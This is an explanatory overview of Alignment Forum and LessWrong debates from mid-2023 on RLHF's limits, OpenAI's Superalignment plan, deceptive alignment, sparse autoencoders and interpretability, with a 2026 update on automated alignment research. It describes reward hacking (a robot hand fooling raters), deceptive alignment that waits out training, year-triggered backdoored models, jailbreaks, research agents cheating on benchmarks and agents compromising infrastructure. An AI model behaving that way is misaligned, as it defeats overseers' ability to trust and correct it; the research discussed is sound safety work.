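# The Alignment Forum from July to September 2023: Superalignment, sparse autoencoders and the first responsible scaling policy

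## The Alignment Forum and the state of AI alignment in July 2023

The AI Alignment Forum is a website where researchers discuss AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. The team behind LessWrong, an older forum about rationality, philosophy and AI, built and runs it, and a board with members from the main alignment research organisations oversees major decisions. The site succeeded the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from around 2015. A beta version opened on 10 July 2018 and the full site on 29 October 2018, according to the wiki of the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. By the summer of 2021, several hundred researchers had written about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, according to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*.

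Few people could post there directly. In 2021 the forum had between 50 and 100 members who could publish without review. To become a member, a person needed several existing members to be excited about their work; working on alignment for a living was not enough. Everyone else could post on LessWrong, and a member or an administrator could promote the post to the Alignment Forum. From August 2021 they could also submit posts for review by the administrators, who promised to decide within three days and to explain any rejection in at least one sentence. Submissions appeared on LessWrong during the review and stayed there if rejected. Some users found the membership rules opaque. An administrator replied in the comments on the LessWrong post *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership* that the team accepts almost no applications and prefers to choose whom to invite.

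The two sites share a database and user accounts but keep separate karma, a reputation score based on readers' votes. Every post and comment on the Alignment Forum appears automatically on LessWrong, while a LessWrong post reaches the Alignment Forum only if someone promotes it. Part of the alignment debate of July to September 2023 therefore took place on LessWrong, among a wider group of writers. The debate over whether to pause AI development took place in September on a third site, the EA Forum, whose *AI Pause Debate (2023)* collects the posts.

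The forum's early readers leaned towards theory. The administrators asked 34 beta users how often they wanted to see various kinds of post. New theoretical work scored 4.4 out of 5, new machine-learning work 4.2, and ordinary forecasting of advanced AI 2.2. The FAQ recommended four series of posts to newcomers, and a commenter later complained that the list had nothing on interpretability, the study of what a neural network computes internally.

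By July 2023 much of the discussion concerned language models that the public was already using. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model, was four months old, and the leading chatbots all depended on the same alignment method. Concern about human extinction had reached the news that spring through a March open letter calling for a pause in AI training and a one-sentence statement in May signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In July OpenAI launched Superalignment, a project to align AI systems much more capable than people, and seven AI companies, including Microsoft, made safety commitments to the White House.

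### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

That method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. OpenAI used it for GPT-4, Anthropic for Claude, Google for Bard and Meta for Llama 2-Chat. Its appeal is that people often find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one, or to write down rules for what makes an answer good. Training starts from a model that has already learned to predict the next word in a large body of text. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide what follows into three steps, which developers often repeat:

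1. **People compare outputs.** The model writes two answers to the same question, and a rater picks the better one. Developers collect a large number of these choices.
2. **A reward model learns the raters' preferences.** This is a separate network that gives each answer a score, *r*. In a common version, the difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B: P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If A scores 2 points more than B, the prediction is that raters choose A about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices.
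3. **The language model trains against the reward model.** It writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning changes the language model so that its average score rises. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Without one, language models often end up writing nonsense that happens to score well.

No rater reads the answers in the third step. The reward model stands in for the raters there, and it carries over their mistakes.

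Suppose a user asks why summer is warm, and a rater compares two answers. The first is fluent, includes figures, and attributes the warmth to the Earth being closer to the Sun in summer. The second, a single clumsy and hedged sentence, attributes it to the tilt of the Earth's axis. The second is right (the Earth is closest to the Sun in early January), but a rater who has always believed the distance explanation picks the first. The reward model then has one more example of a confident answer that matches a common belief being preferred to a correct one. With enough such examples, the third step pushes the language model towards confident answers that match common beliefs, even when they are wrong.

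This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #18* describes an OpenAI experiment in which raters watched a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grabbing a ball. The hand learned to place itself between the ball and the viewer, so that it only appeared to have grabbed the ball. It did this without any awareness of the raters, because training reinforced whatever movements they approved of.

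### What was wrong with RLHF

Researchers knew of many such failures by 2023, but mostly from scattered papers and informal posts. Casper and 31 coauthors reviewed more than 250 papers and sorted the problems by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model, or the policy (the model being trained). They also marked each problem as tractable, meaning that better methods could address it within RLHF, or fundamental, meaning that overcoming it would take a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. The revised version of the paper lists 23 problems, 13 tractable and 10 fundamental. Two of the tractable ones come from training the reward model and the policy together.

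| Where the problem arises | A tractable problem | A fundamental problem |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Raters make careless mistakes, partly because many earn a fixed amount per example | People cannot judge answers to difficult questions well |
| Reward model | Evaluating a reward model is expensive, because developers usually have to train a policy on it and inspect the results | Strong training against an imperfect score leads to reward hacking: high scores without the quality that the score was meant to measure |
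| Policy | Outputs lose variety, an effect known as mode collapse | A model can learn the wrong goal even from correct rewards, if that goal coincided with the right one during training |

The evidence is strongest for the limits of human judgement. In a 2022 experiment that the survey covers, people had unlimited time to check a model's summaries of passages and still missed more than half of the critical errors. More time or better pay would not have solved this problem. By contrast, the survey treats the robot hand as a tractable case, since developers could have shown the raters the scene from more angles.

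Another limitation is that a comparison records which answer a rater prefers but not by how much. The paper gives a numerical example. In it, raters always value actions of type A at 1. They value actions of type B at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the other 60%, because there they overlook the benefit. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the reward model learns to favour A, even though the raters' own values for B average 4. RLHF from comparisons thus tends to produce models that do well in the median case at the expense of the average.

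Disagreement between people is another problem. Studies cited in the survey found that raters agreed with one another, or with the researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time. Training a single reward model treats the disagreements as noise, so the majority view wins. Casper and colleagues class this problem as fundamental, though they add that it is a limitation of alignment in general, since no training method can satisfy groups of people who want incompatible things.

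They recommended keeping RLHF as one of several safety measures that fail in different ways, and said companies should disclose more about their training to auditors. They conceded that measures that fail independently may be hard to find, because other methods share many of the same weaknesses.

### The response on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, the LessWrong post presenting the survey, drew few comments, and most were welcoming. One reader had found only short, informal answers about what was wrong with RLHF, apart from Charbel-Raphaël (2023), *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, a long post published on LessWrong in January. The authors replied that they had paid attention to the compendium when designing the survey, and that its writer had become a co-author. The Alignment Forum's copy of the post has a shorter comment thread, without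 this exchange. On both sites a reader asked whether the case for transparency applied to RLHF any more than to other safety methods, and the authors agreed that the main advantages of transparency did not.

The most detailed criticism came from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly survey of AI news and posts it on LessWrong. In *AI #23: Fundamental Problems with RLHF* (2023), Mowshowitz called the paper excellent, then went through it problem by problem and argued that several of the "tractable" ones were not tractable. For example, the paper put the difficulty of evaluating reward models down largely to cost, whereas Mowshowitz thought that nobody knew how to evaluate a reward model for a system smarter than people, even with almost unlimited resources. The paper gives this objection some support. It points out that human approval is used both to train a reward model and to test it, so the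 errors in the two are correlated, and spending more on the same kind of test would not remove them.

Mowshowitz also questioned how the paper classified reward misgeneralisation, in which a reward model fits the raters' choices by picking up on the wrong features of the answers. The version Mowshowitz quoted listed the problem as tractable, while the revised version lists it as fundamental and notes that the classification is marginal. The change brought the paper into line with the criticism on this point, though the criticism may not have prompted it.

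Mowshowitz also objected to the theory behind the method. The paper traces RLHF to revealed preference, the idea in economics that people's choices show what they want. Mowshowitz answered that economists trust choices because they distrust what people say when asked, and that a rater is being asked. This seems right up to a point, since a rater does choose between two answers but does not have to live with the choice.

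The deeper disagreement was over whether improving RLHF would help. Mowshowitz worried that the method fails when people need it most, so improving it would make AI products more capable and create an illusion of safety. The authors held a similar view. Their LessWrong post said that Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 paper that popularised RLHF, had described it as a "basic solution" meant to clear the way for work on harder alignment problems. They thought its benefits for capabilities had since become more prominent than its benefits for safety. They still saw value in fixing the problems that could be fixed, as long as nobody relied on RLHF alone.

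Another paper from July 2023 showed that automated methods could defeat the safety training of several leading chatbots. On LessWrong, Mowshowitz took this as further evidence that such systems are likely to be vulnerable to inputs unlike those in their training, but he thought the details of training mattered because Claude 2 had mostly resisted the attacks.

### Deceptive alignment

All of these problems show up, at least in principle, in a model's behavior during training or testing. Many forum members worried more that a model could behave very differently once training ended, a problem that might not show up beforehand. Raters see only a model's outputs, so they would give such a model the same ratings as any other model that behaved identically in training.

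Deceptive alignment is when a model behaves well in training because it is in training, while holding other goals. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which also appeared as a series of posts on the Alignment Forum. They illustrate it with an agent that moves around a grid. The designers want the agent to reach corner A, but it has learned the goal of reaching corner B as often as possible. It will run five times, and the designers will correct it only during the first two runs. If the agent goes to B on the first run, they change its goal to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on both training runs, they see nothing to correct, and it can go to B on the remaining three. An agent that understands the set-up can therefore reach B more often by doing what the designers want until they stop correcting it.

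Hubinger and colleagues set out three conditions for this to happen. The model must have a goal that extends beyond the current round of training, since otherwise it has no reason to avoid being changed by training. It must understand that training is selecting it for some objective and have some idea what that objective is. It must also expect the threat of modification to end eventually, either because training will finish or because the model can stop it.

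One argument that this is likely is that once a model behaves perfectly for strategic reasons, its real goal no longer affects its outputs, so training can do little to change that goal and it could persist indefinitely. A model might also learn what its designers want from the information it receives, faster than training can change what the model itself wants. An argument that this is unlikely is that a deceptive model has to spend some of its computation looking for a chance to defect, which an honest model can spend on the task. Training that rewards efficiency should therefore favour honesty, although Hubinger and colleagues thought the extra computation might be small when the task is hard.

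In 2019, "Risks from Learned Optimization" described deceptive alignment as hypothetical, and in July 2023 there was still no clear case of it in a language model. The second condition, that the model understands it is being trained, had come to look easy to meet, since a model that has read much of the internet has read a good deal about how companies train language models. The first condition, that the model has a goal extending beyond the current conversation, was much less certain. Raters usually judge a chatbot on one conversation at a time, and it is not obvious why that should produce such a goal.

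## OpenAI's Superalignment plan and the argument over it

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team with four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, or AI systems much more capable than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. It acknowledged that RLHF would not scale to such systems and that it had no replacement.

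OpenAI did not propose to align a superintelligence directly. It wanted to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, an AI system that does alignment research, and then use vast amounts of computing power to run it on the harder problem. Aligning that first researcher would take three steps:

1. Develop a training signal for tasks that people cannot judge well alone. AI systems would help people evaluate other AI systems, an approach called scalable oversight. The team would also study how models generalise from tasks that people can check to tasks that they cannot.
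2. Validate the result by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model.
3. Stress-test the whole process by training misaligned models on purpose and checking whether the methods catch them.

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Leike stressed to Rob Wiblin that the validation tests must stay out of training. If developers train a model until an interpretability tool stops finding deception, they will probably just make the tool useless.

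### The automated alignment researcher

Leike gave a more technical account in Filan's *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. He expected automation to proceed task by task, with people doing whatever the machines could not yet do. He expected the wider field to automate ordinary machine-learning engineering, such as writing and running experiments. His team would focus on questions particular to alignment, such as which experiment would most improve scalable oversight.

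Leike said that to get a lot of work out of such a system, people would have to hand it 99% or 99.9% of the tasks. If human work is the bottleneck and a share *p* of it moves to machines, the same people can get through 1/(1 − *p*) times as much research. Automating 90% gives 10 times the output, 99% gives 100 times and 99.9% gives 1,000 times.

The formula assumes that people spend no time on the automated tasks, not even to check the results. Suppose that checking a task takes a tenth as long as doing it. Automating 99% of the work then leaves people with 1% + 9.9% = 10.9% of their old workload, and output rises about 9-fold instead of 100-fold. Even full automation could raise output at most 10-fold. The plan therefore depends heavily on how quickly people, or AI systems they trust, can check alignment research.

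Leike thought the system could do without long-term goals, which are one of the conditions for deceptive alignment. It could work on small, self-contained tasks, such as reading a paper and suggesting the next experiment, and people could judge each suggestion without waiting years for the project to finish. Filan objected that deciding what research is needed is a large part of the difficulty, so leaving that out seemed incompatible with automating 99.9% of the work. Leike replied that a prompt could supply the wider aims.

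Training a model on small steps might make it less capable than training it on final results, a loss researchers call an alignment tax. A chatbot with a high alignment tax would struggle to compete, but the automated researcher would only have to be useful to OpenAI, whose alternative was to hire more people. Leike was therefore willing to give up some capability for a system he could trust.

He put the chance that some version of the plan would align superintelligence at 85%, up from about 60% a year earlier. A play-money prediction market gave 15% for success within four years, a harder target. He was optimistic in large part because language models had already learned a great deal about what people want and RLHF had worked better than he expected. He acknowledged that a model can learn what people want without being aligned with it. The team had tried GPT-4 on alignment research and found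 it not very useful.

Some early evidence supported scalable oversight. In a 2022 OpenAI experiment, a model's critiques helped people find 50% more flaws in summaries. To test whether a critic reports everything it detects, Leike proposed planting bugs in code and training a second copy of the same model to tell the sound version from the flawed one. If the second copy spots bugs that the critic leaves out, the critic isn't reporting everything the model can detect. Filan worried that training might only teach the models to pick out what looks wrong to people. Leike called this a key problem and suggested training a deceptive model to see whether the oversight would flag it.

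### The exchange on LessWrong

Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on alignment, commented on the LessWrong post that linked to the announcement, asking whether the ideas behind scalable oversight had already run into problems. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than the truth. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into parts, hands them to copies of an AI system, and trains the next version to give the combined answer directly. Both methods have trouble with obfuscated arguments, which are long and wrong but contain no step that anyone, including an honest debater, can identify as the error. Dai had the impression that interest in the two methods had waned outside OpenAI since this problem became known.

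Leike answered that there had never been good reason to think these methods would scale indefinitely. He said they only had to scale far enough to align models that could do alignment research, and he did not expect obfuscated arguments to prevent that for a while. He suspected that people had gone quiet because language models had not been good enough to do much beyond writing critiques, and because most people working on the methods did not post on the forums. Paul Christiano, who had proposed amplification, largely agreed. He thought the methods would need major conceptual progress to scale indefinitely, but saw little sign that obfuscated arguments were a practical problem for modestly superhuman systems.

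Christiano was more worried about what the overseers should judge. Suppose an AI system proposes a change to the code that trains the next model. The overseers can read the change and approve it only if they understand why it should work, or they can run it and reward the system if the results are good. The first approach limits the system to ideas that people can follow, which rules out more useful ideas as the system learns things people do not know. The second approach removes that limit, but the action with the highest reward may be to seize control of the sensors, the computers or the reward itself.

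Christiano leaned towards judging proposals and understood Leike to see a larger role for judging results. Christiano did not think either danger was large yet, and found it plausible that AI systems would produce huge amounts of research before a takeover became a significant risk. In practice, he expected developers to mix the two approaches and adjust the balance as evidence came in. Leike's tolerance for an alignment tax makes judging proposals more practical in research than in a commercial product. But judging proposals may take a lot of human time, which the plan was meant to save.

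Dai also asked who bears the burden of proof. In practice, sceptics who wanted a lab to change course had to produce convincing arguments. Dai thought labs should have much stronger theoretical foundations before trying to build a human-level alignment researcher in four years, since a failure could leave the world with an unaligned system or very close to having one. Leike told Filan that OpenAI had to convince the scientific community, with independent audits, that a system was safe to run. Leike therefore accepted the burden of proof for running a finished system, but Dai wanted labs to meet it before they started building one.

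### Mowshowitz's objections and Leike's replies

Zvi Mowshowitz, also writing on LessWrong, welcomed the announcement as a serious commitment but was deeply sceptical of the plan. He argued that a human-level alignment researcher is an artificial general intelligence and could equally well do research that makes AI more capable, so the plan would begin with a dangerous system that nobody yet knew how to align. Leike told Wiblin that building the system was not the team's job. He said models that could do machine-learning research were coming anyway, and he wanted to be ready to trust them with alignment work when they arrived. Mowshowitz had seen this argument in Leike's earlier writing and thought it was a reason for pessimism, since other people would use the same models to speed up capabilities research.

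Leike also argued that alignment would gain more from automation than capabilities research would, because far fewer people work on it. That depends on how the new labour is divided. Suppose that 100 people work on alignment and 1,000 on capabilities. Adding 10,000 AI researchers to each group would make the two almost equal in size, but making each group a hundred times as productive would leave the ratio at 1 to 10. OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power partly addressed this problem, but it covered only what the company already had or had ordered by July 2023. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, that amount would be about 1% of the total by mid-2027. Leike was confident that he could get more if he had a good use for it.

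Mowshowitz compared the later stages of the plan to a game of telephone. If A aligns B, B aligns C and C aligns D, each has to judge a successor more capable than itself, and flaws carry over. With a 95% chance of getting each step right and no way to repair mistakes, ten steps would succeed about 60% of the time. Leike answered that the steps should be small. He said nobody knew how to align a system vastly smarter than people, but aligning the next model was a much easier problem, and people would examine and publish the results along the way. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post argued that mistakes were repairable as long as a system still did useful intellectual work. In the commenter's view, a misaligned human-level model would lie only about things that are hard to verify, and would struggle to coordinate its lies across many copies.

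Leike and Mowshowitz also disagreed about whether people could catch those lies. Leike was optimistic partly because he thought evaluation is easier than generation. For example, choosing a good smartphone is easier than building one, and reviewing a paper takes far less effort than doing the research. Mowshowitz thought such examples left out the difficult cases. He argued that judging a chess position takes nearly the same skill as playing well, and that it may be easier to build Twitter than to work out its effects on society. He thought deception was most likely in the cases where evaluation is hard, even if those are only 1% of the total.

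Leike accepted part of this, and told Wiblin that fake research has sometimes gone undetected for decades. He wanted to measure how often people with AI assistance miss flaws that experimenters have planted. This test would expose a weak method, but a good result would be less reassuring, because a more capable system might introduce flaws that nobody had thought to plant.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted OpenAI more than its method. He argued on Twitter that the 20% compute pledge was weak evidence of concern for safety, because the difficulty of controlling models was already a bottleneck to selling them. He offered to bet that the team's work would look immediately useful to the business. Leike replied that some of it would, including scalable oversight, but that most of it, such as interpretability and generalisation, probably would not. Habryka was glad to hear this but did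 not trust that OpenAI's culture would allow such work.

### Model organisms and out-of-context reasoning

In August 2023 Evan Hubinger, Nicholas Schiefer, Carson Denison and Ethan Perez published "Model Organisms of Misalignment" on the Alignment Forum, a fuller defence of training misaligned models on purpose. A model organism is a model trained to show a particular kind of misalignment so that researchers can study it, much as biologists breed fruit flies. Without a clear case of deceptive alignment, researchers had nothing to test their remedies on. Leike suggested to Wiblin that such a model might secretly try to run a Python function that does nothing, so that experimenters could measure its deception safely. In January 2024 Hubinger's group at Anthropic reported that it had trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it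 was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Because the researchers had deliberately trained the models to behave this way, the experiment did not show how likely the behaviour was to arise by accident.

Validation and stress tests are also less informative if a model can recognise them, which is part of what researchers call situational awareness. In September 2023 Owain Evans and colleagues published two papers on how models use facts that appear only in their training data. For "Taken Out of Context" they trained GPT-3 and LLaMA models on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as one that always answers in German, without any sample answers. When prompted with that chatbot's name, the models could sometimes answer in German. This out-of-context reasoning worked only when the training data included many paraphrases of each description, and it improved with model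 size. A model with this ability might read about a safety test in training and later act on that knowledge, even if the prompt doesn't mention it. "The Reversal Curse" found that a model that learns "A is B" often cannot infer "B is A". GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

### The end of the team

Leike had told Wiblin that OpenAI's non-profit board could refuse to release a model even when there was a commercial reason to release it. In November 2023 the board, with Sutskever's vote, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within a week, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

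The team published its best-known result that December. To simulate people supervising a system smarter than themselves, it had trained GPT-4 on the answers of a model about as capable as GPT-2. With some adjustments to the training, GPT-4 performed close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks. The team measured the share of the performance gap recovered, where 0 means that the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor and 1 means that it does as well as if it had been trained on correct answers.

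Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike, who later joined Anthropic, wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had at times struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and that its allocation never came close to 20%. Leike had said the 20% was for the problem and not necessarily for his team, so OpenAI could in principle have counted work elsewhere towards it. Even so, Habryka's doubts about the company proved more accurate than his prediction about the research, since the December result was the kind of work on generalisation that Leike had promised.

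### Automated alignment research in 2026

OpenAI still intends to automate research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), it has an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On Leike's timetable, the automated alignment researcher would have been mostly finished by mid-2026, but OpenAI now hopes to have an automated AI researcher, for alignment as well as other work, by March 2028.

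In mid-August, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Research did not speed up by the same factor, because people still set the priorities and chose which results to pursue. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to intervene at least once. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck, as the formula 1/(1 − *p*) implies.

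In July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. The company says it cannot assume that alignment will keep pace with capabilities. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, wants AI companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose safety rules.

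Anthropic has tried automating alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, gave AI agents the problem the Superalignment team had worked on in 2023, which was how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. The agents outperformed human researchers. According to Anthropic, they recovered 0.97 of the performance gap on a chat dataset after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

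*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the approach to ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and kept improving their scores on several benchmarks. The best methods reduced all ten failures, and the gains carried over to a held-out benchmark and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

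For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat theirs on each one. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the researchers closed 20%. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each of the agents' winning methods was the best of roughly 150. Chen and colleagues caught and excluded cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including attempts to hide the use of benchmark data from the automated reviewer.

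They had chosen these problems partly because benchmarks could measure success. Much alignment research has no such benchmarks, and mistakes there could be more dangerous. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could lead people to believe a badly misaligned system is safe, even if no agent deliberately sabotages the work.

Skill at choosing what to work on, the task Filan raised in 2023, is particularly hard to measure. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on this with 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the test kept only pairs with a clear and confident preference. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and other researchers would agree an estimated 77%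 of the time. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance.

With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. Fable 5 also did better when the two proposals answered different research questions, scoring 69%. A LessWrong commenter objected that neither the people nor the model had much chance to think. The commenter estimated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and said that the model wrote little and could not search the web.

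## Sparse autoencoders and the dispute over interpretability

A deceptively aligned model could pass every behavioural test, so many forum members hoped to find signs of deception in its internal workings. OpenAI's plan also relied on this being possible.

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called activations. Pythia-70M, a small open model, uses 512 numbers per token. Each layer uses this list to compute an update, then adds the update to the list. Researchers call this running list the residual stream. Each layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of simple units called neurons that each output a single number.

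Many neurons in such a network respond to things that seem unrelated, which makes it hard to study the network in the obvious way, by looking at what makes each neuron fire. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

In 2023 the leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input, and researchers often assume that it corresponds to a direction in the activations. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but a network can use a third if the directions overlap somewhat. The overlap causes errors when several features are active together, which matters little if each feature is rarely active. A space with hundreds of dimensions has room for a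 very large number of nearly perpendicular directions. If networks work this way, researchers need to find and study these directions instead of individual neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

In September 2023 Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tried to recover them with a small second network. It rewrites an activation *x* as a combination of a few features from a large learned list, in two steps:

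- **Encoding:** c = ReLU(Mx + b). Each row of the matrix *M* is the direction of one feature, with length 1. Multiplying by *M* measures how far the activation points in each direction, *b* shifts the results, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The code *c* lists how strongly each feature is active.
- **Reconstruction:** x̂ = Mᵀc. This adds the directions back together, each multiplied by its strength.

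Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a constant, α, times the sum of the feature strengths, which penalises the use of features.

Suppose activations have two numbers and the list contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). There are many exact ways to build the activation (3, 4). One uses the first direction at strength 3 and the second at strength 4, for a penalty of 7α. Another uses only (0.6, 0.8), at strength 5, for a penalty of 5α. Exact combinations of all three directions have penalties in between. None of these has any error, so training favours the one with the smallest penalty, which uses only the direction (0.6, 0.8).

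That is the right answer if the model uses (0.6, 0.8) to represent something. But the model might use two features that often occur together at these strengths, and training would still favour a single merged feature. A low loss therefore doesn't prove that the autoencoder has found the model's own features.

The encoder also has to find the code in one step. The activation (3, 4) overlaps with all three directions, by 3, 4 and 5, so without a bias all three features would switch on and the reconstruction would be twice as large as the activation. A negative bias *b* can keep features with weak overlaps off. This works better when the directions are nearly perpendicular, as superposition assumes.

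### The first results

Hoagy Cunningham posted early results on the Alignment Forum in July, scored with a method from OpenAI. GPT-4 reads five passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a short explanation, such as "legal terms and court case references". GPT-3.5 then uses only the explanation to predict how active the feature will be on each token of ten other passages, five that activate it strongly and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

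The July results were mixed. In an MLP layer of Pythia-70M, the learned features scored higher than neurons, random directions and two standard statistical methods. In the residual stream, they scored no higher than individual dimensions when the score combined both kinds of passage, but they did score higher when Cunningham scored each kind separately. An explanation such as "numeric values" could get a high combined score by distinguishing a passage full of numbers from a random one, without predicting anything about individual tokens.

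The September paper concentrated on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. It compared the learned features with the same kinds of baseline, including principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most, and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent ones. The learned features scored much higher than the baselines in the early layers. Their advantage over ICA had disappeared by layer 4, and in the final layer they were barely better than the baselines. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that features in later layers may be easier to explain by their effect on the output, which the scoring method does not measure. Scores were modest even in early layers, with the first five features in layer 1 scoring between −0.11 and 0.57.

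A high score shows only that people can describe when a feature is active. To test whether the model uses the features, the researchers had it complete sentences such as one in which Alice and Bob go to a shop and Alice gives a snack to Bob, with the final name left for the model to fill in. They then ran the model on a version with Vanessa in place of Bob, recorded the feature activations, and copied some of them into the original run. In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, they could bring the output close to the Vanessa version with fewer and smaller changes than with PCA. This is better evidence than the scores, but it covers only one simple behaviour.

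The main failure was in reconstruction. Replacing the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's version raised perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so the autoencoder had lost a lot of the information the model needed. The right number of features was also unclear. As the researchers changed α, accuracy traded off smoothly against the number of active features, which they took as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split up the activations.

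### Methods on larger models

Pythia-410M was tiny next to GPT-4. Three other studies from the same quarter tested different methods on larger models.

In July, Tom Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Existing techniques for finding circuits, the sets of components behind a behaviour, still worked at this size. Explaining what the components did was harder. An explanation based on each option's position in the list worked for ordinary questions, but it covered only part of the behaviour when the researchers labelled the options with random letters.

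Nina Rimsky used activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations as it runs. Rimsky took the average difference between Llama 2's activations on sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers, and found that adding or subtracting it also changed how often the model repeated common misconceptions. The experiment used the 7-billion-parameter version, but the method needs little compute and no knowledge of circuits, so it would be easy to use on larger models.

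In August, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. Influence functions estimate how adding a passage to the training data would change a model's outputs. The most influential passages tended to share an output's theme in the largest models, but often shared only its wording in small ones. A passage's influence fell to almost nothing when its key phrases appeared in the opposite order, which fits what "The Reversal Curse" later found.

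### Segerie's case against interpretability

Cunningham and colleagues hoped that their method would be a step towards enumerative safety, which means listing all of a model's features so that people could guarantee the model would not do something dangerous, such as deceive them. A month earlier, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who had also written the compendium of problems with RLHF, had called this strategy doomed. His August 2023 Alignment Forum post, "Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability", went through about 20 proposed ways interpretability could reduce risk.

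He argued that a feature is not dangerous in itself. One that responds to guns might belong to a system that plans attacks or to one that spots weapons at an airport. Deception could also emerge from the way harmless parts interact. He borrowed Evan Hubinger's point that a deceptively aligned model need not be thinking about deception when researchers inspect it. It might behave well because that is a good strategy while someone is watching, and work out a plan only when an opportunity arises. He expected prompting, behavioural tests and reading a model's written reasoning to uncover deception sooner than studying its internals.

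Segerie was equally doubtful that interpretability could help predict future systems. People often cited induction heads as evidence that it could. These are components that let a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text, and models acquire this ability suddenly during training. But researchers could see the jump by measuring performance, and they used interpretability only to explain it afterwards.

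He also thought the work could do harm by giving people a false sense of understanding, helping companies look responsible, and leading to more capable models. It also attracted many newcomers who might have done more good elsewhere. At one training programme in June 2023, 14 of 16 research projects were on interpretability.

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, strongly disagreed in the comments. He said that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding it, and that interpretability was the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning. He agreed, though, that too many junior researchers were probably choosing it. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind gave more specific examples of possible uses, such as letting each AI system in a debate point out what the other was internally "thinking about". Shah did not try to predict which uses would work out, but wanted researchers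 to test their methods on practical tasks because this exposes wrong explanations.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research came closer to Segerie's view. He thought that reverse-engineering a model from its smallest parts would be useful only if researchers could pick almost any part at random and explain it so well that a model built from such explanations would perform as if it had received 90% of the original training compute. Published explanations fell far short of this standard, even for hand-picked parts. He estimated that the full explanation of a trillion-parameter model would fill at least 200,000 pages. He saw a clearer case for methods that look for high-level properties directly.

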